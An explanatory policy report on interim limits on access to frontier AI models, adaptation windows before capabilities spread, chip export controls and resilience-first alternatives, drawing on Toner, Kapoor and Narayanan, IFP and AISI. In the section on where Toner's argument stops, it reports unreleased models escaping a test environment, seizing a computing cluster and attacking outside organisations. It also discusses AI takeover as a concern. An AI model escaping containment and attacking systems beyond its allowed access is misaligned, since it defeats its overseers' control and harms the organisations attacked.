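# Interim nonproliferation measures for frontier AI and the time they buy for resilience

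## The dispute and its basic terms

Interim nonproliferation measures for artificial intelligence are limits on who can use or obtain a dangerous AI capability, meant to last only until defences against it are in place. At first only a few developers have a system with such a capability, but months or years later anyone can run an equivalent. The dispute is about what governments and companies should do in between, and whether they have enough time to achieve much.

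Software hacking is the clearest case so far. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability on record, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to give an attacker access or control. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing and did not release it to the general public. Anyone planning defences that month had to consider that, within a year, anyone might be able to run a model with the same ability on rented hardware.

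A model similar to Mythos Preview appeared after about five months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. At first only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Z.ai then released it for anyone to download. By late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote on Anthropic's behalf that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. On a test built from known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of free ones.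 Z.ai has a reason to present its own model favorably, and its scores also put GLM-5.3 near the top.

### Open models, closed models and two kinds of remedy

For this report, the relevant difference between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 is who holds the weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. The developer of a closed model, such as Mythos Preview, keeps them. Users send in requests, and the developer or a licensed host can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, publishes the weights, and anyone can download, alter and run them on private machines. AISI points out that publication permanently ends all those forms of control, because nobody can recall the copies. It also grants that openness has benefits, since users can keep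 their data to themselves, adapt the model to a special task and rely on it not changing, and some safety research needs the weights.

Nonproliferation is a term from nuclear arms control, where it means keeping weapons, and the materials for them, from reaching new holders. In AI, it includes guarding model weights against theft, not publishing them and vetting users. Resilience is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm once a capability is widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by where a measure acts in the chain of events. Some measures change which capabilities developers build, or who gets them. Others act later, taking the capability and its spread as given, and make an attack harder to attempt, less likely to succeed or less damaging when it does. Against attacks on a power grid,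 these could include better detection of intruders, faster repair of software flaws, backup power for hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid.

Trusted access does some of both. Under such an arrangement vetted defenders get a model early, or with fewer restrictions, while the public gets a limited version or none. Project Glasswing withheld a capability so that defenders could use it first, and Anthropic credits the programme with the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. (Somebody still has to fix them.)

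### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Much of the disagreement about limiting access is about what the limit should target. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target aims at the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do, while one with a fixed-capability target aims at a particular level of ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, however cheap that level becomes to reach.

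The distinction matters because training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching a level that somebody has already reached keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. The computing needed to train it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule aimed at GPT-3's level of ability would have applied to all 29 that year and to more every year after, while a rule aimed at the frontier would still have applied to only a few large firms in 2024.

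Toner considers export controls on chips useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight processors in a basement. She thinks they are a much more realistic way to reduce the number of players who can build the computing clusters that frontier training requires, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

Misuse by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals falls under fixed-capability targets. A group that wants to shut down a power grid needs only a model good enough for that job, and that model keeps its capabilities when a better one appears.

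A model that could break into a system last year may fail once defenders have used a newer model to help repair it, so the level of ability that attackers need can rise. But it rises only where somebody has done the repairs. That is why it seems right to treat this as part of the defensive work, as Toner does, and not as a reason to restrict access in general. Her argument also excludes the race between great powers to build the most advanced systems and the danger that such a system escapes human control. Neither concerns a fixed capability that becomes cheap.

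### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between the first clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Toner calls it the "adaptation buffer". As a formula:

W = (date of wide availability) − (date of clear forecast)

A forecast is clear when informed people can tell which ability is coming and what attackers could do with it. A capability is widely available when people whom no developer has vetted can obtain it, usually because someone has published the weights of a model that has it. Both dates are approximate. The window between them had opened for building exploits by 7 April 2026 at the latest, when Anthropic warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Toner judged that the forecast was already clear at the time of her writing for models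 that help novices make known pathogens, and she cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

Some descriptions start the buffer later. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes it as the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide accessibility. AISI writes of a "preparation time" in which defenders can already use the leading closed models. The months between forecast and demonstration help with only some defences. A hospital can buy generators based on a forecast, but defenders cannot scan code with a model that does not exist yet.

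Let D be the time that the defences take, counted from the same clear forecast. If D is no greater than W, the defences are ready when the capability spreads. If D exceeds W, the window closes too early, and the shortfall is D − W. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the forecast comes in month 0, an equivalent open-weight model in month 12, and the defences take 18 months. Society then spends six months exposed. Delaying availability, forecasting earlier or building faster would each close the gap:

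| Change (all numbers invented) | Clear forecast | Wide availability | W | D | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | month 0 | month 12 | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Delay availability by six months | month 0 | month 18 | 18 months | 18 months | none |
| Forecast six months earlier | month −6 | month 12 | 18 months | 18 months | none |
| Build six months faster | month 0 | month 12 | 12 months | 12 months | none |

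Interim nonproliferation measures delay the availability of dangerous AI capabilities. Early testing, such as trials of how much a model helps people with biological tasks, can allow those capabilities to be forecast sooner. Money, staff and trusted access speed up the building of defenses. These gains add up, so two months from each of the three would help as much as six months from any one.

The table, however, makes all three look more effective than they are. An earlier forecast helps only if someone acts on it, and a delay helps only if defenders keep working during it. W and D can also depend on each other. A limit that keeps a model away from attackers may also keep it away from many defenders, and if a six-month delay adds six months to the time needed to build defences, the shortfall stays the same. Some hospitals and power companies will also finish their defences long before others,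 so a six-month shortfall leaves only some of them exposed.

### Many windows

The record of 2026 is already too uneven to speak of a single window for AI, or even for AI hacking. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview mainly because of what the model could do with flaws once it had found them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their chief concern was its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks. Open-weight models caught up earlier at finding flaws. In June Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that it roughly matched Mythos at that task.

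Building exploits took longer. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, reports that Kimi K3 built no exploit that gave full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged about 20. Yet in one attempt out of ten, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded companies, but it shows that a model can lag far behind on one hacking skill and less far on another. GLM-5.3 came a few weeks later and built 50 exploits, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

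Even then, open models still failed at a harder task in at least one test. In *php2shell*, the security firm Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for a flaw in PHP, a language used by much of the web, and asked them to adapt it to a realistic server. Two closed models succeeded, in about three and a half and six hours, while the open model GLM-5.3 had not broken into the remote server after more than 20. One firm's trial with one exploit is weak evidence, but it suggests that the window for this skill was open in October 2026, after the windows for finding flaws and for building exploits had largely closed.

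Biological risks from AI follow a different timeline from other AI risks. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan stress in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a biological attack needs materials, special equipment and practical know-how that a model alone does not supply.

The length of the window also depends on the attacker. A state may not have to wait for anyone to publish weights, because its own companies can train a comparable model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. A criminal group without such resources depends on what it can download, steal or rent, and needs members skilled enough to use it. It also has to make money. Hacktron suggests that stolen data is often hard to sell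 and that prison is a deterrent, which would help explain why criminals leave many exploitable flaws alone. A novice must wait longest, until a model can supply the missing skill as well as the exploit. Lambert describes an exploit that steals files from anyone who visits a certain web page in Firefox, but the attacker still has to set up the page and bring victims to it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W is 6 months for a state, 12 for a criminal group and 24 for a novice. Defences that take 18 months would be ready in time for the novice but too late for the other two. The attacker with the shortest window is not necessarily the most likely to attack. Bernardi and colleagues note that small groups may be more willing than states to strike critical infrastructure because they have less to fear from retaliation. Anyone who claims that a control "buys a year" therefore has to specify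 the capability and the attacker.

### Authoritarian misuse, and the three positions

The phrase "authoritarian misuse" can mean two different things. One is that an authoritarian government uses AI to repress its own people or threaten others. Toner had this danger in mind when she discussed, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, reports that the United Arab Emirates would obtain hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips; she described the country as an autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. The other is that a government misuses the controls themselves, even a democratic government that introduced them for good reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they warn that licensing could give officials continuing authority over which models and research anyone may publish. The gradual version of this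 second danger can be called authoritarian creep, in which state power over research, publication and private conduct grows through controls introduced for security. A single measure can reduce one danger and increase the other. For example, a strict licensing system might keep a capable model from a foreign autocracy but also create a powerful tool for censorship at home.

There are three positions on these questions. Supporters of lasting nonproliferation want to keep models with catastrophic potential away from malicious actors indefinitely. Supporters of interim measures, including Toner despite the title of her essay, want to delay the spread of particular capabilities temporarily and use the time to build defences. Supporters of resilience first, such as Kapoor and Narayanan, want to focus mainly on defences and leave access to models broadly open. The positions overlap, because Toner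 finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, have in mind a delay of a year or two, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

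## The case for limiting access, for good or for a time

### Lasting nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for lasting nonproliferation, modeled on how governments treat weapons of mass destruction. Toner calls it an unusually clear statement of the position. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI.

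*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence to manage rivalry between great powers, because a state that bids for dominance in AI has data centres that its rivals can sabotage. A terrorist group has little of that kind to lose, so the nonproliferation part of the strategy tries to deny it the capability. This part has three pillars. Compute security means tracking where advanced chips are, so that they do not reach the wrong buyers. Information security means guarding the weights of models that people could misuse. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker who gains access to it. Together, the three pillars address attackers who train a model, steal one or sign up as customers.

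Toner sets out the reasoning behind this kind of strategy in five steps:

1. AI is advancing quickly, including in coding and scientific research.
2. At some point these abilities could make it much easier for bad actors to do massive harm, for example by hacking critical infrastructure or releasing new biological weapons.
3. There are enough bad actors in the world that some will try.
4. Society cannot reliably prevent such attacks at present, and a single one could kill thousands or even millions of people.
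5. The only way to manage the risk is a strict nonproliferation regime that prevents wide access to the models.

She accepts the first four and thinks the fifth is probably wrong.

The fifth step is tempting because, when one success is a catastrophe, cutting the number of capable attackers can greatly reduce the risk. But it does not follow from the first four steps, because better defences can also reduce the risk, and those steps do not establish which approach is easier for a government or which will last. If n groups each try once, with the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a hundred groups have a 1 percent chance each (both numbers are invented). The chance of at least one success is then about 63 percent. Keeping the capability from ninety of them lowers it to about 10 percent. Defences that lower each group's chance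 to 0.1 percent, with all hundred still trying, also bring it to about 10 percent.

### Why a fixed capability is hard to lock away

Toner's main objection is that a lasting regime has to get stricter every year to remain equally effective, because the price of a fixed capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Nuclear controls would then have become more invasive and less effective over time. At first governments could monitor just large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Later they would have to monitor much smaller stocks and many more people. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

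Real nuclear technology did not go that way, but she argues that AI is doing so quickly, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in a 2026 report that developers may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year at using computing power in training. At that rate, and with the price of computing held constant, a capability that costs a hypothetical $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in a year, $1 million in two years and $100,000 in three. By then many small firms and private individuals could afford to train it. Capabilities spread even faster when somebody publishes a model's weights, because others can then use the model without training their own.

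*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests features built into the chips' firmware. Toner is pessimistic that these would stop terrorists, but she thinks they might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement about the most advanced systems.

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion by considering the supply of materials. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot do without. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have already moved restricted chips into China on a large scale, according to reports the commentary cites. Chinese firms may also learn to make comparable chips, and better algorithms reduce the number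 a developer needs. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that even with uranium as a bottleneck, nuclear control took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

The commentary's contrast between nuclear weapons and AI does not carry over to terrorism. The contrast is that a country either has nuclear weapons or lacks them, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance. That seems right for military and economic competition. But a group that wants help with one pathogen needs only a model good enough for that pathogen. This kind of misuse therefore has a threshold, much as nuclear weapons do, and supporters of nonproliferation are right to worry about who crosses it. However, crossing it keeps getting cheaper, which makes their task harder.

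None of this addresses the view that no adequate defence will ever exist. If that were true, D, the previous section's term for the time that defences take, would be infinite, and any finite delay would only postpone the disaster. Society would have to choose between permanent control, however invasive, and living with the danger. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have followed this reasoning and argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution. The belief has some basis in biology. IFP argues that biological attacks cost less than the defences against them, take less time to deploy and gain more from advances in AI, because attackers mostly lack knowledge while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. But costly defences can still work, and IFP recommends several. The disagreement between lasting and temporary control therefore depends largely on whether D is long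 or infinite, and the answer may differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

### The argument for a temporary delay

Toner is open to all three pillars as parts of a broader strategy. She also sees value in the delay that existed when she wrote in 2025, when companies kept their most advanced new models private and openly available equivalents followed months or years later. If that sort of friction counts as nonproliferation, she writes, she is in favour of it. She wants any such delay to be limited, targeted and accompanied by better forecasting of particular dangerous capabilities. The work done during the delay can include many measures unrelated to AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how to recover from a large cyberattack.

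Laid out as premises, the case for an interim measure is as follows:

1. The capability would do serious harm if it became widely available before defences were ready.
2. It has not spread yet, but it will.
3. A limit on access can postpone the spread by a useful amount of time.
4. Defenders will use that time.
5. The limit will end.

A person can accept some of these claims for one capability and reject them for another, so it helps to ask what evidence would disprove each one.

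**Serious harm.** For biology, the natural evidence is an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. A well-run trial in which novices gained nothing from the latest models would undercut the case for restricting those models. IFP reports that the measured effect on novices was not significant as of mid-2025. It adds that leading models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including those that test the practical skill of fixing a failed laboratory procedure, so the older result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. For hacking, the release of GLM-5.3 created a natural experiment, because anyone can download this open-weight model, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. If a year passes without a rise in serious intrusions, probably either the harm was smaller than people feared or the defenders who had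 early access repaired enough in time. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on both failed and successful attacks.

The case for a temporary limit assumes that the capability will spread but has not yet done so. If it stays expensive and rare, lasting control might be feasible. If it is already out, a limit delays nothing, and this is easy to miss. In a report from the summer or early autumn of 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model of Mythos Preview's ability widely by the end of the year, which would have left about four months to prepare. GLM-5.3 was available for download by late September. Toner also mentions that somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case controls on new models would come too late.

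Training a comparable model takes time even without new controls, so a measure should be judged by how much delay it adds. If a developer cut off from whatever the measure restricts, whether chips, stolen weights or the outputs of leading models, still produced an equivalent model on schedule, that would be evidence against the measure. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nonproliferation can buy a few months at most, and that a government trying to maintain a longer delay will need increasingly demanding controls. A few months is enough time to fix a known browser flaw but far too little to build a vaccine factory, so their estimate, if correct, would defeat the case for buying time to build some defences but not others.

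The premise that defenders will use the time may be the weakest, and it is the easiest to check. If a government restricts a model for six months, somebody can count how many hospitals and utilities repaired their systems in that time, and whether they did so faster than before. If the pace did not change, the restriction gained nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and note that even measures with support on both sides of the debate had produced no concrete federal action when they wrote. They also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could break a nonproliferation regime all at once, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had been building defences in the meantime. A delay may even make officials more likely to neglect those defences, if they come to believe that the danger is safely confined to a few companies.

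**The limit will end.** If this premise is false, the limit turns into the lasting regime that Toner argues against, whereas the failure of another premise would make the limit useless and perhaps harmful. Past controls offer some evidence in both directions. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, so they did end, but it took outside pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more that AI will not be the last powerful dual-use technology, and that governments will therefore keep finding new reasons for control. The same could happen within AI, whose hacking abilities double roughly every five months, according to IFP. If every new level of ability brings its own temporary restriction, some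 restriction could always be in force even though each one expires on time.

All five premises have to hold, which is more demanding than it may look. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80 percent chance, conditional on the ones before it, should give all four only about a 41 percent chance. This calculation somewhat understates the case for interim measures, because a delay can be partly useful and defenders can use part of it. It is still a reason to be suspicious of arguments that establish the danger at length and then assume the other premises.

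### Where Toner's argument stops

Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail, but she argues that making the most of existing buffers is a better bet than trying to restrict access forever. She thinks society's chances are poor if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems.

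Several threats at once are harder to handle partly because the same people are needed to defend against each of them. Suppose that two capabilities will each become widely available in twelve months, and that one team could build the defence against either in twelve months. Either defence alone would be ready on time, but if the team has to build one after the other, the second will be a year late. (These numbers are invented too, and more money or staff could shorten the work.) A plan that looks adequate for each threat on its own can therefore fail for all of them together. Toner adds that even a single threat may be too much if the buffer turns out to be very short or if the necessary changes prove extremely hard, such as overhauling security at critical infrastructure providers.

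She sets loss of control aside because it has no precedent. Societies have usually adapted when technology gave criminals stronger tools, something they have long experience with. But they have never dealt with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. Limits on access also do little about this danger because it can begin before anyone outside the company has access. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping the weights from terrorists would not have prevented that. It did help that the models were still running on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could shut them down.

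Toner suspects that unstated worry about loss of control explains some of the bitterness of the public debate. She finds that advocates of nonproliferation who want only a short delay often worry at least as much about AI takeover as about misuse. Because takeover sounds wacky to outsiders, they argue in terms of bioterrorism, which sounds respectable. Their listeners then think they are proposing a permanent anti-terrorist regime, and reasonably object that it would be invasive and ineffective. If she is right, stating these fears openly would resolve part of the dispute between the first two positions.

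### Extending the American lead

IFP makes a different argument for buying time, based on the risks of automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" this development. IFP thinks the risks are uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and it recommends lengthening the American lead over China as part of the preparation. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to build resilience and more leverage in international negotiations, and would let American companies move computing power from automated AI research to safety, security and ordinary commercial use.

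IFP estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about eight months, and credits the lead to chip export controls that give the United States roughly ten times as much AI computing power. It estimates that tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) might add about seven months more. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from the American AI industry, which would benefit from the protection. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years.

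Suppose the leader has R times the follower's computing power and training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. If computing power were all that mattered, the follower would need about log R / log g years to match what the leader can do today. If g is ten, a tenfold advantage gives the leader one year and a hundredfold advantage gives two. This model is too simple, and it gives longer leads than IFP's own figures for the present gap. But it shows why even very tight chip controls delay the spread of capabilities without preventing it. Each further tenfold restriction adds the same amount of time and is presumably harder to achieve than the one before. AI Frontiers' commentary similarly argues that export controls give a country a window before its competitors catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it.

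A lead over China also differs from an adaptation window, which ends when anyone at all can use a particular capability. The lead is measured between the two countries' most advanced systems, so it is a frontier target in Toner's terms. Extending it lengthens the window only if the first open-weight model with the capability comes from China. This was a fair assumption in 2026, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both came from Chinese companies. If an American developer published an equivalent model first, the longer lead would not keep the capability from a criminal group. And if American companies used the lead to advance faster, they would bring the next dangerous capabilities forward and might leave defenders with several windows to deal with at once. To address this, IFP proposes that companies use some of the lead to work on safety and resilience. IFP concedes that high-risk capabilities will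 eventually spread widely whatever the United States does, and that restricting closed American models reduces risk only temporarily.

### What makes a measure interim

Proponents can call almost any restriction temporary. To justify the term, a restriction seems to need a stated threat, a programme of defence that the delay is meant to serve, and either an end date or a test everyone can use to know when to lift it.

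The threat has to be specific enough that somebody could show it to be over. "Models that turn known browser flaws into working exploits without expert help" is a better description than "advanced AI", because there will always be some advanced AI. IFP gives similarly precise examples of possible triggers for action, including an AI system that finds efficient ways to break a widely used form of encryption. It offers these as illustrations, not proposals, and they mark when a measure should begin. The measure would also need a criterion for when it should end.

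Supporters of restrictions also need to state their scope. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want extraordinary restrictions to say in advance where they would draw the line, such as whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. If supporters cannot say, Kapoor and Narayanan think it is reasonable to expect their demands to keep growing as AI improves. The request seems fair even to someone who disagrees with the rest of their essay, and supporters of interim measures should find it easier to answer than supporters of lasting ones.

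A defensive programme consists of named people with money and a schedule. Without one, a restriction may still spare the public some months of danger, but the danger will be as great when the restriction ends as when it began. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a crucial complement to limits on the capability itself. An interim measure depends on that complement more than a lasting one does, because the reason to accept it is that something else will replace it.

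A fixed end date is simple, and officials cannot argue about whether it has arrived, but it may come before the defences are ready. An exit test follows the defences more closely. It might require, for example, that nine in ten hospitals have installed the repairs for the flaws that a restricted model found. However, the agency that runs the restriction may also judge the test, and it may never be satisfied. A government could combine the two by setting a fixed date and allowing renewal only if the agency publishes evidence of what defenders achieved in the meantime and what they still have to do. A later section discusses whether courts and legislatures can hold a government to such terms.

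By these standards the American government's 30-day early access programme, which IFP mentions alongside Project Glasswing, looks interim. It is short, and defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same model. Thirty days may well be too few, but that doesn't make the programme less interim. The tighter chip controls that IFP recommends are harder to classify. IFP justifies them partly as a way to buy time for resilience and partly as a way to maintain American leadership in AI over the long term. The work of building resilience could one day be finished, but maintaining leadership has no natural end. IFP asks that any measure target only serious and irreversible harms, be worth having even if the risks prove small, and avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. These are sensible protections, but none of IFP's five criteria requires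 a control to expire.

A restriction should also end when it no longer delays anything. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, withholding Mythos Preview could do little to stop people with rented hardware from gaining a comparable ability to build exploits. Withholding a closed model might still be justified if it remained ahead at some other skill, such as adapting an exploit to a well-configured server. But that would be a new restriction against a different threat, and whoever imposed it should give the public a new justification and end date.

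## The case for resilience first and for wide access

Opponents of nonproliferation make two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that governments should focus mainly on defences, because no limit on access will last long. The other is that defenders gain more than attackers when capable models are easy to obtain. Many people accept both, but someone who accepts only the first may want more money for hospital security and still welcome a developer's decision to withhold a dangerous model for a few months. Others want open models for reasons that have little to do with security. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, for example, objects to restrictions mainly because they would harm innovation and liberty.

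### Resilience first

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If that chokepoint fails, protection is lost everywhere, whereas defences spread across society fail more gradually. An attacker who steals a password at one hospital still has to overcome that hospital's backups, and is no closer to breaching the hospital in the next town. Because they expect a restriction to delay proliferation by a few months at most, they consider investing in such defences the urgent priority.

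A government could do both, but Kapoor and Narayanan explain why it might not. The executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own authority, and doing so is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Resilience needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and early warning systems, and they don't think the American federal government is good at any of this. Their own proposal may fail for that reason. One reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, replied that everyone is in trouble if safety depends on the government functioning properly.

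Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is automated bug-finding. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code. For years both have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them for free. They still became defensive tools, because people working on defence paid for much of their development and defenders could use them more effectively, with deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether language models, which build on these tools, call for extraordinary measures when fuzzers did not.

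The fuzzing precedent is good evidence about finding flaws but weaker evidence about exploiting them. A fuzzer typically produces a crash. A developer can start a repair from that, but an attacker still has to turn the crash into an exploit, which few people can do. When a model such as Mythos Preview can supply a finished exploit, defenders lose some of the advantage they had when everyone had only fuzzers.

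Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions did not go smoothly, and they think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. By their account, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) dealt with the problem without limits on who could use a computer. They expect AI to upset the balance between attack and defence again, and to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They grant that short-run limits on access might help, but they mainly want somebody to pay experts to attack these institutions' systems, with AI's help, and report the weaknesses before criminals find them.

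Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives another reason to build defences away from the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, because the harmful part of the plan is elsewhere. The developer must therefore have the model either refuse honest users or help some criminals. Email filters and browser warnings work no matter who wrote the message. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that refusals slow casual attackers, but don't think refusals should be the main defence.

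### From capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to look for such defences. They divide the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps and ask what could interrupt each one. Their running example is spear phishing, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient.

| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing messages | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
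| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | Gradual release; closing the accounts of people who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal has the model write to employees of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: making staff contact details hard to find; credible threats of punishment |
| Initial harm | A message fools an employee, and the criminal gets into sensitive files | Defence: staff training; warnings on suspicious messages; a colleague's approval for access to the files |
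| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: false documents among the real ones; incentives for experts not to work for that state |

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Expected loss is roughly n × p × L, where n is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and L the loss when it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million. If avoidance halves n, defence halves p and remedy halves L, it falls to $2.5 million. If the defence then fails completely, the loss rises only to $5 million. A restriction that prevents seven in eight attempts would also reduce the loss to $2.5 million, but once it fails the loss returns to $20 million, which illustrates Kapoor and Narayanan's chokepoint objection.

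The arithmetic may overstate how much resilience helps, because the three layers can fail together. For example, a small manufacturer that has no one to train its staff probably has no one to plant false documents either.

According to Bernardi and colleagues, society adapts by repeating a three-step cycle. It identifies and forecasts risks, develops and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked. A bank might notice that clever phishing messages are getting through more often, try warning labels on half of its employees' mail, and extend them to everyone if fewer people click. Governments can start the cycle early. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI bug-finding to spread.

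The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. This differs a little from the ability to withstand an attack, since a country could have strong defences today and still be slow to notice the next threat. The cycle can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms became widely understood, and that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can carry out solutions. If one cycle takes three years and a new dangerous capability arrives every year, society's defences will always lag behind the newest threats.

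So the framework doesn't favour resilience first over interim measures. Bernardi and colleagues themselves recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages, to give society more time to adapt. They also recommend that defenders use these models to repair flaws faster than people with widely available models can exploit them. Toner proposes something similar.

### Wide access

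*AI as Normal Technology* links resilience to access. Kapoor and Narayanan want to prevent a concentration of power, and they write that this often means making powerful AI more widely available. They admit that this could be dangerous if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a narrower argument, about cybersecurity alone. Attackers can use a leading model to find flaws and break into networks, but defenders can use the same model to find and fix those flaws first. Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage because there are far more of them and they have far more of the processors that AI runs on. They also control the software and networks under attack, and can check a program before any attacker sees it. AI may add little to what a skilled, well-funded team can do,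 since such a team can already break into any organisation it likes with traditional techniques. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong motive to adopt new tools quickly.

On this view, restricting closed models mostly hurts legitimate users. Saxe argues that serious attackers are unlikely to rely on these models because the developers' security teams watch for abuse and block it. An attacker can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He grants that attackers would benefit, but he worries more about democracies running much of their infrastructure on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls.

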